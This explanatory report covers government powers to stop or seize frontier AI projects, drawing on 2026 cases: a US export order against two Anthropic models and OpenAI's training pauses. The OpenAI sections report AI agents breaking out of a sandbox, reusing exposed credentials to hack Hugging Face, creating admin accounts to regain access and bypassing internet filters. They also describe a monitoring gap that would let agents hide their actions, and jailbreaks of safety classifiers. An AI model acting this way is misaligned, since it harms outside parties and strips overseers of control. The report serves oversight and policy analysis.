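# Government emergency powers to stop or take over a runaway AI project

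## What it means for a government to stop an AI project

In June 2026 the United States government issued an order barring foreign nationals from using two commercial models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, made by the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers worldwide because it concluded that it could not otherwise be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

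Governments have long experience of grounding aircraft, recalling drugs and closing reactors, but very little of halting AI projects. The hard case is a project that is accelerating faster than its developers or the state can manage. To step in, a government would need to decide quickly what exactly to stop and which law allowed it to do so. The United States has no single comprehensive federal law governing the development, use or deployment of AI, as lawyers at Cravath, Swaine & Moore point out in Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). Officials there have mostly had to work with statutes that Congress wrote for other purposes.

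### Training, weights and inference

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training is the computation that sets them. The developer starts with random weights, then uses thousands of specialised chips to adjust them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting huge quantities of text and other data. In later stages, the developer rewards the model for doing tasks well. A single training run can last months at a frontier developer, a company that trains models at or near the limit of current capability.

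During a training run, engineers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that a hardware failure doesn't force them to start over. If officials order the chips switched off, the developer loses only the work since the last checkpoint, and anyone who has that checkpoint can resume training on another cluster that is large enough. Switching off the chips therefore only pauses the run unless someone also controls the checkpoints.

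Inference is running a trained model to produce answers or actions. Running one copy takes far less hardware than training the model did, and anyone with the weights and enough computers can do it without the developer's help or knowledge. A government concerned about a model therefore needs to know where its weights are.

The line between training and inference may be getting less sharp. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities let a model with 27 billion weights edit those weights with training tools switched off. The best edit raised its accuracy on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The evidence is thin. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions in that series, smaller versions made no edit or broke themselves, and nobody had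 replicated the work when the newspaper reported it. If the method did scale up, though, an order that forbade "training" but allowed inference would not stop a model from improving itself this way.

### Why the acceleration would happen indoors

Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model, before or without any public release. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research, point out that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. Internal models may also have looser restrictions than the public versions. Researchers routinely experiment with variants that never refuse a request, and a model that helps to build its successor may need access to the company's code, computing clusters and perhaps model weights. Stix and colleagues say that much of their account is speculative,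 since companies publish little about internal use.

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. A developer finishes a model and gives it to its own researchers first. The model writes code, runs experiments and suggests changes to the training method, which helps the researchers finish the next model sooner, and that model is better at the same work. If each round shortens the following one by enough, progress keeps accelerating. It levels off if good ideas get harder to find or computing power runs short. A company can do all of this without selling access to its models. Stix and colleagues give two reasons it might prefer not to sell access to its best model: the model could be worth more as a substitute for scarce AI researchers than as a product, and selling access would help competitors catch up.

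There was little outside evidence of how much AI was speeding up any company's AI development until November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported on eleven weeks of research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace, with about 80% of the acceleration tentatively attributed to AI assistance. The public had never used the models behind the speed-up. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, with training runs that ended between July and October.

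The estimate is uncertain. METR said the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), and Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. A doubling is not an explosion, either. Humans still ran the research, and METR cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*.

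After several incidents in which autonomous AI agents hacked outside systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary worldwide slowdown. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. It rated the model as its first public release to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to company documentation quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

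### Five things a government might stop

"Stopping an AI project" can mean at least five different things, and an order that stops one can leave the others running.

If a government stops a training run, the developer ends the jobs on its cluster and no new model appears. Existing models keep running, including whichever one the researchers were using to plan the run.

A government might stop a company from using its AI internally. This matters most in an intelligence explosion, because internal use drives the loop and is also the use outsiders can see least. A few proposals now address it. According to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, California Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations in November 2026 that would require companies to disclose the computing power they devote to automated AI research, and would let the state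 restrict it where it carried catastrophic risk. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking a bill in Congress to add disclosure and audit duties for AI that builds AI.

Public access is much easier to stop. Customers reach most frontier models over the internet, on computers that the developer owns or rents, so the developer can cut them off within hours. Much of the support for a government off switch concerns this kind of access. Anthropic said in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process, and Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap in which a business group, the Leadership Now Project, asks for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Unless such an order defined deployment to include internal use, a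 company could obey it while its own staff kept using the model to build the next one.

A government can forbid a developer to publish or transfer a model's weights, or require it to guard them better, but such an order does nothing about copies already on machines the developer does not control. Al Bayan reports that the California recommendations acknowledge how hard it would be to disable models already running on independent servers.

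Finally, a government might cut the supply of computing power by acting on chipmakers, cloud companies, data-centre operators or electricity suppliers. This is the only one of the five that could work without the developer's cooperation, which would matter greatly if the developer refused an order or had lost control of its own systems. But shutting down a data centre that trains a frontier model could also cut off thousands of unrelated customers. Denying a developer new chips leaves it with the ones it already has, and it can rent chips it cannot buy. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against such renting, after Chinese developers had rented time on restricted chips in overseas data centres, according to Lau and colleagues.

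### Five kinds of legal power

The simplest legal tool is a stop order, a binding instruction to stop training, running or offering a model. California's recommendations would let state officials issue one on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control, meaning that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly correct or stop it. The order would take effect immediately while a court reviewed it, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The recommendations are not law, and California currently has no such authority.

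Under compulsion to supply, by contrast, the state tells a company what it must do. The American example is the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones (the priorities power) and direct the distribution of scarce materials, services and facilities (the allocations power). During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal agencies used the priorities power to get masks and ventilators on a government timetable. In theory, an administration could use the same powers to restrain AI companies, by allocating chips only to those that met safety conditions or by ordering the rest to put other work first. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was in force, concludes that this would be an unprecedentedly aggressive use of the Act, and an unlikely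 one. That forecast predates 2026, but the Act's ordinary purpose is still to get more of something made.

A government can stop an activity that already needs a licence by refusing or revoking the licence. Export control is the main example that touches AI in the United States, and the June 2026 order was of this kind. The Commerce Department lists more than 3,000 items that need a licence for some or all destinations. Its rules count showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so they can apply within a company's own offices. The department can also send a company an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies it that it needs a licence for a stated item. But the rules generally leave out software that its maker has published without restriction, so they largely do not cover openly released models. They also do not set up a licensing system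 for building models, and the memorandum on existing authorities concludes that a full system of that kind would almost certainly need new legislation.

A government can also take over a project, either by taking ownership or by occupying the premises or directing operations while the owners keep their title. A takeover changes who controls the project but does not necessarily stop it, since the government may decide to finish a training run it has seized. Stix and colleagues say in a footnote that frontier companies might one day merge with government projects or undergo "soft" nationalisation, and that many of the dangers of internal deployment would remain.

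Lastly, some legislatures allow ministers to make general emergency regulations, which are temporary laws on almost any subject for as long as a crisis lasts. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 gives ministers this power. They can use it against a danger that nobody foresaw, but the event must fit a general definition of an emergency, and an AI laboratory making unusually good progress may not seem to qualify.

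### Powers in law, standby powers and claimed powers

Officials can today use powers already in law, such as export licensing, on their ordinary statutory terms. They know how to use these powers and courts know how to review them, but the powers may be poorly suited to the problem.

A standby power is one that a legislature grants in advance, for use only when a stated condition is met. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that a Democrat and a Republican introduced in the US House of Representatives in 2026, would create one. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the Homeland Security secretary could issue graduated orders, up to a full shutdown, after finding that an AI system had, for instance, sabotaged an instruction to shut down or unintentionally caused at least ten deaths. Granting the power in advance lets legislators debate its limits calmly and gives companies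 time to prepare, but legislators may guess wrong about what the emergency will look like.

A president or government that claims an inherent power asserts that the office itself carries authority to act in a crisis, even without a statute. Courts decide later whether that was true. The standard example is President Truman's seizure of the American steel industry in 1952. Even a weak claim can be effective in the short run, because a company may obey an official order before any judge has ruled.

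### Seven questions to ask of any such power

The legal category says little about how a power would perform in an actual emergency. That depends on the answers to seven questions.

1. What triggers it? A trigger can be an event, such as deaths or a sabotaged shutdown, or it can be a forecast. Event triggers are easier to prove, but a project that is merely going very fast might never set one off. Forecasts are easy to dispute: METR had eleven weeks of privileged access and still could not say whether Anthropic's pace had risen by a third or tripled.

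2. Who decides? It may be a president, a minister, a regulator or a judge, and they differ in how much technical staff they have to tell them what is going on, and in how exposed they are to political pressure.

3. How fast does it act? An order that takes effect at once and faces review afterwards can stop a model the same day. A revocation that requires notice, a hearing and an appeal may take longer than a training run.

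4. Does it reach training and internal use? A power over sales, exports or public release may miss both.

5. Who reviews it? Courts, legislatures and independent bodies can all do so, before or after the order bites. Review is worth less to a company that cannot see the evidence against it. Anthropic complained in June that the government's letter gave no specific details of its national security concern.

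6. When does it end? Some powers lapse on a fixed date and others last until the official who used them relents. The June order ended after 18 days, when the Commerce Secretary wrote to say that the models no longer needed a licence, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports.

7. Who holds the weights afterwards? Deleting them would end the project more surely than any pause, but it would also destroy the evidence of what went wrong. The AI Kill Switch Act would have the developer preserve them, Anadolu Agency notes, which leaves the company able to start again once the order lifts. A government that takes its own copy has acquired the system it judged too dangerous to leave running.

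## Stopping a training run in practice: OpenAI's pauses of 2026

OpenAI halted parts of its AI development twice in the second half of 2026, first in the summer, after its AI agents attacked another company, and again in September, after a model in training got around OpenAI's internet restrictions. No government ordered either pause. But OpenAI published a good deal about what it shut down, in what order, and what it missed, so the episodes give some idea of what a compulsory stop would involve.

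### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets that developers share. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It ran them as agents, which can use software tools and act on their own, and switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to customers. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release and that only a few of its staff used.

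OpenAI meant the agents to stay inside a sandbox, an environment cut off from the internet. The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages, as OpenAI explains in its technical report on the incident. They reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their tests, and got in with the help of login credentials its users had left exposed online.

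OpenAI's agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed a security incident on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July staff found that their agents had collected the same credentials that an attacker had taken from Hugging Face. OpenAI began containing the agents that day and disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July.

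OpenAI noticed that something was wrong eight days after the break-in began. It took another day to work out that its own agents were probably responsible, by which time the attack had been over for a week.

OpenAI could have discovered the problem much sooner. The agents had been leaving each other notes in the software service since 12 May, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. An internal team saw some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the service had crashed, OpenAI discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks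 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the company's report as an admission that it missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published a 91-page analysis of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out May and June, when staff could have caught the problem early.

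### The August pause

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI paused inference in its research clusters for any frontier model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a restricted way of running code, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. OpenAI described these steps in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, a post of 18 August 2026. It also disclosed there that it had paused reinforcement learning, the reward-based later stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment.

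Another reason for the pause, besides the attack, was early evidence that Astra, a model OpenAI was then developing, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattack ability in the company's internal safety policy. Many jobs involving Astra were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was also still on hold, while smaller runs continued and the company used them to test its safeguards. OpenAI has said that the pause did not halt all research.

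The wording of the two-week pause would be a poor template for a government order because it would leave out the kind of model that caused the emergency. The pause covered models "intended for deployment", and the model that did most to attack Hugging Face was not one of them. OpenAI had dealt with that model separately in July.

### The September pause

Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI tightened its security after July, but not enough. On 20 September, a model in training was trying to answer a question about a person who had written a blog post. It was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the company's filtering of DNS, the system that translates web names into numerical addresses, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot, according to Business Standard's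 *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

The breach did little harm, but the attempt to stop the run went badly. Monitoring flagged the breach in 15 minutes (Forkast, *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet*, 2026). The run should then have shut down automatically but didn't, which caused confusion about whether anyone should stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. A month earlier, OpenAI had said it expected its teams to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false.

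OpenAI then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models. This pause was much wider than the one in August, because it covered internal use as well as training and applied whether or not OpenAI planned to release the model. The company said it would never resume training the model that had got online.

The wider pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Before restarting, it cut its most advanced models off from the live internet during training and set teams of its strongest models to attack the new defences. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*, reports that these models found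 real flaws, including ways to break out of the virtual machines meant to hold them, and that the company fixed the flaws. OpenAI expects future models to find more flaws.

OpenAI had made that testing a condition for restarting, so at least some of it must have taken place during those 11 days, when the company's most capable models were officially not using tools. An exception for testing makes sense, since it is hard to know whether containment works without running the model inside it. A compulsory order would need a similar exception, and officials would have to decide how much of a developer's computing could count as safety testing.

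Anthropic made a comparable change on 9 October, when it cut live internet access from all its internal evaluations, Constantin notes.

### Finding the run

A government would have to learn of a problem before it could order a stop. The research model behind the July attack had no customers and few users, so officials who watched only released products would have had no reason to look at it. The earliest public sign of trouble came from Hugging Face, which knew that somebody had broken in.

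Officials could look for physical signs of a training run. Frontier training needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and chip sellers and power companies have records of who buys from them. Those records can show that a site is busy, but not which model is running there or whether the chips are training a new model or serving customers of an old one. To learn that, officials need the developer to tell them or an employee to come forward.

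A project may extend beyond the developer's own sites. In July the agents worked in OpenAI's research clusters and got into a cloud service that the company used for part of that system. They also stored stolen credentials in somebody else's account on an outside storage platform, and launched part of the attack from an application that a third party ran on another company's cloud. An order that listed only OpenAI's own sites would have missed the storage account and the application. A developer may also rent computers abroad, where an order may have no force.

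### Giving the order and halting the jobs

The order would normally go to the developer, since its engineers know which jobs belong to the run and can end them without stopping other jobs. If the developer refused, the government could turn to the data centre's operator, which can shut down machines but may not know what is running on them.

A government order to stop an AI project works only if the recipient can carry it out. A frontier developer may not have a single control that stops a given model everywhere. In August 2026, OpenAI was still building tools to find and halt all evaluation jobs of a given type across the company, and in September its automatic shutdown failed on a single training run. A bill in Congress would require developers to maintain a working shutdown capability, but without regular drills nobody would know whether it worked until an emergency.

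People also have to know who decides whether to stop. In June the on-call staff advised against stopping the test, and in September staff were confused about what to do after the automatic shutdown had failed. OpenAI's plans after the July attack included clearer triggers for raising an alarm, named teams to respond, and rules on who may pause or end an activity. A government would need its own version of all three. It would also need officials on duty at night who can understand the evidence, and a way for an engineer to check that an urgent instruction to shut down a very expensive run really comes from the state.

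Staff might not be the only ones who control the systems they are trying to shut down. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used to pass messages, and began to rebuild a whole cluster. Ending the agents' jobs would not have been enough, because the agents had left keys and code behind. The day before, agents running a different internal model had found these and used them to regain administrator access.

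### Cutting the network or the power

Officials who could not rely on the developer's staff might cut the connections to the site instead.

Cutting the network is the gentler choice. OpenAI did a version of this on 20 July, when it initially blocked all outgoing traffic from its research jobs. A network cut stops agents from reaching outside systems and stops anyone from copying the weights out over the internet, but it does not necessarily stop training. A run that has its chips and data in one place can continue without a connection, and since September OpenAI has trained its most advanced models on a stored copy of the web. Isolating training in this way makes it safer, but also makes a network cut less likely to interrupt it.

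Cutting the power is a crude way to stop the chips. Data centres have batteries and generators that take over when the grid supply fails, so somebody has to shut those down on site as well. The largest AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts, and a grid operator would want warning before that much demand disappeared, because a sudden drop can disturb the supply to everyone else. Cutting the power also erases the machines' working memory, including evidence of what the agents were doing.

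The effect of a power cut on other people depends on who uses the site. If one developer uses the whole building, the cut stops its training and possibly takes its public products offline. If the operator rents machines to many companies, the cut might also take down a hospital's records system. Staff can halt a run with far less disruption. OpenAI shut down one family of models and started rebuilding a research cluster in July, and it says the incident did not affect the availability of its products.

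For these reasons, a government would probably do best to cut the network first, then have the developer's staff end the jobs under supervision, and cut the power only if the developer refuses or has lost control of its own systems.

### Finding every checkpoint

When staff halt a run in an orderly way, they can save a final checkpoint. This preserves evidence but also the most advanced version of the model, so someone has to restrict access to it. After the July attack, OpenAI moved the checkpoints of the affected models to restricted storage, deleted the copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

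OpenAI's shutdown shows how hard it is to find everything that uses a model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was off. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the research model, including models derived from it. On 29 July, nine days after containment began, it found and shut down another, little-used checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI had full access to its own systems, a strong motive to be thorough, and help from outside experts. An inspector who arrived with a court order and didn't know those systems would have a harder time.

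An order would also have to specify which related models it covers. A developer can use one model to generate training material for another, or continue training from an old checkpoint under a new name. OpenAI chose to include derivatives in July. If an order named only one model, the company could comply and still keep closely related models running.

### Stopping the developer's own use

To interrupt an intelligence explosion, an order would also have to cover the finished models the company's researchers use. OpenAI has shown that it can suspend this kind of use. In an earlier case, staff saw unwanted behaviour in a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI says it paused access, wrote new tests based on what had happened, strengthened the safeguards, and let staff use the model again under monitoring. Outsiders had no part in the decision.

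The September pause also covered internal inference, but only inference with tools. As worded, it would still have let a researcher ask a model for an experiment design or a page of code, as long as the model replied only in text and a person did the rest. That is slower than letting agents run the experiments, but it might still speed up research. A government that wanted to completely stop the loop of AI speeding up AI research would have to forbid all use of the model for that research and check what thousands of employees were typing.

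### Checking that nothing restarted

OpenAI announced its October restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It disclosed its two-week August pause only after the pause had ended. The pauses were voluntary, so OpenAI did not have to give earlier notice, and outsiders learned from the company itself when training had stopped and restarted.

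Independent checks have so far been limited. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this when they reported on 22 October. The monitoring weakness is a particular problem for a government, because inspectors checking that training had stopped would rely on the same kind of records.

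OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but none of these bodies answers to the state.

A government could place inspectors on site with access to the system that assigns jobs to chips. It could list the sealed checkpoints and check later that nobody had opened them. It could also monitor electricity use and inspect any data hall that returned to full load after a stop order, although the developer might only be serving customers there. These measures would not reveal a restart on rented machines elsewhere unless companies that rent out computing power had to report large customers.

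Permanent monitoring would also use computing power. OpenAI estimates that its new system for monitoring its models needs about 20% as much as the inference it monitors.

### What a halt leaves intact

A successful stop ends the computation but leaves most of what the project has produced. Sealing the developer's checkpoints does not affect copies of the weights that a thief or an employee made before the order.

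The knowledge of how to build the model is even harder to control. The engineers remember which training methods worked and which failed, how they prepared the data, and roughly how much computing power each stage took. Much of the cost of a new model goes into learning this, so a team that lost every checkpoint could rebuild the model for less than it first spent. An order to switch off machines cannot erase this knowledge, and the staff could take it to another company or country.

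OpenAI's record suggests that a short pause changes little. The company abandoned the model that had got online on 20 September and held back the planned release of another, GPT-6.1 Astra, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra 47 days after training resumed.

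## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and restart, but Anthropic had no such choice when the June order led it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Herrera and Nolan (2026) say in *The week that changed AI* that this was the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

### From launch to shutdown in three days

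Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to sell without strong restrictions. Fable 5, the general release, came with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which chosen organisations use Anthropic's models to find and fix security holes.

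National security officials were already uneasy about that programme. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the Washington Post, report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic was also fighting the Pentagon in court over being labelled a supply chain risk.

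Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or way around Fable's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy added that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him.

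On Friday the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to either fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that the government had never before suggested that exporting Fable threatened national security. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts could be true if officials first asked on the Friday. It is also unclear what the 90 minutes refers to, since the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) describes it as the time Anthropic had to comply with the order itself.

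### Why an order about foreigners shut out Americans

Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The order therefore covered a customer in Paris, a software engineer on a work visa in Seattle, and Anthropic's foreign employees.

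According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem, because many companies build a model into their own software through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. A request might come from a sales tool or an automated agent, with an unknown employee behind it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies that they might have to trace every connection and work out which of their foreign staff could use the model through it, even indirectly.

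### Release to a list, then to everyone

Senior technical staff from Anthropic reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials the next day. By Tuesday the talks had ended without a deal, according to Herrera and Nolan. An official had told Axios that the models needed to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, dropping the Mythos 5 licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, for their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. In effect, access to the model now depended on a user's employer rather than their nationality. The annex covered more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the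 list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports. Fable 5 remained under the order.

A third letter, on 30 June, removed the requirement for both models. Lutnick addressed it to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Cyber Security News. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

Anthropic made concessions to reach an agreement with the government. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique Amazon had found more than 99% of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. It promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to set aside computing power for government testing. Lutnick wrote on X that his officials had worked with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according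 to Bove (2026). The two sides reached these terms in private, so other developers could not tell from them what would keep their own models on the market.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick's letter gave no reason, but David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, publicly gave one over the following weekend. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises his claim that a trusted partner had shown that a jailbreak of Fable made a cyber weapon possible, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

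Anthropic disputed the seriousness of the jailbreak. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials had provided only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The technique had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. The US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

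Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. It also said that all eight other models it tested, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own small model Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the order removed a capability that anyone could still get from other models.

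Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but its claim is specific enough for others to check, and the government has not published a rebuttal. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads export control at Commerce, told a House committee in July that the decision followed "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked who had made that evaluation, he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested Fable's old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

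A minor jailbreak could still be a warning that somebody would find a worse one. Anthropic expects universal jailbreaks to appear eventually, and thinks no developer can make a model fully resistant. But officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass. Anthropic pointed out that no frontier developer could release a model under that standard.

### The law behind the letter

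The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 is the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, those with both civilian and military uses. It covers technology and software as well as physical goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's agency within Commerce, applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Lutnick's letter cited one provision of the Act and one of the regulations.

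Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the Regulations lets the bureau tell a particular company that it needs a licence for particular exports. To do so, the bureau must find an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

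The bureau does this through an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately, without the months of public notice and comment that a new regulation can require. Commerce has used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. It normally aims them at deals with specific buyers and often follows them with public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*.

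Few officials need to agree to an is-informed letter. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but Kessler testified that these letters do not need their formal approval. The order against Anthropic went through no interagency review.

The letter could apply inside the United States because section 734.13(b) of the Regulations counts releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, before an American chip company shows controlled design documents to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it needs any licence it would need to send them to India.

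### Is a model a controlled item?

To apply these rules to Fable, Commerce had to treat the model as "technology", which the Regulations define as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Lawyers doubted that the model fits this definition. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Lutnick's letter did not identify any item that Fable or Mythos was necessary for. The firm thinks this may be the first time Commerce has tried to control a model itself, rather than its weights or source code.

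Weights are an easier case, because anyone who has them has the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that put the weights of some advanced models on the control list, but the Trump administration announced that May that it was rescinding the rule. Commerce therefore had no ready-made category to use against Anthropic in June 2026.

Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat some of a model's answers as technology. If Fable wrote working attack code for a foreign user, that code might be information the Regulations control, and Anthropic would plainly have released it. This argument supports blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify banning all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to block them, which was the fact in dispute. In any case, the letter was about the models, not their answers.

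### Is using a model remotely an export?

Anthropic's customers receive Fable's replies to their prompts, but never the model itself. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied for years on those opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

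Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds an argument from a 2016 bureau rule, under which potential access to technology alone does not count as a release. The essay also draws a comparison with object code, the form of a program that computers run and people can barely read. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with a lot of work, reconstruct the readable source code from it.

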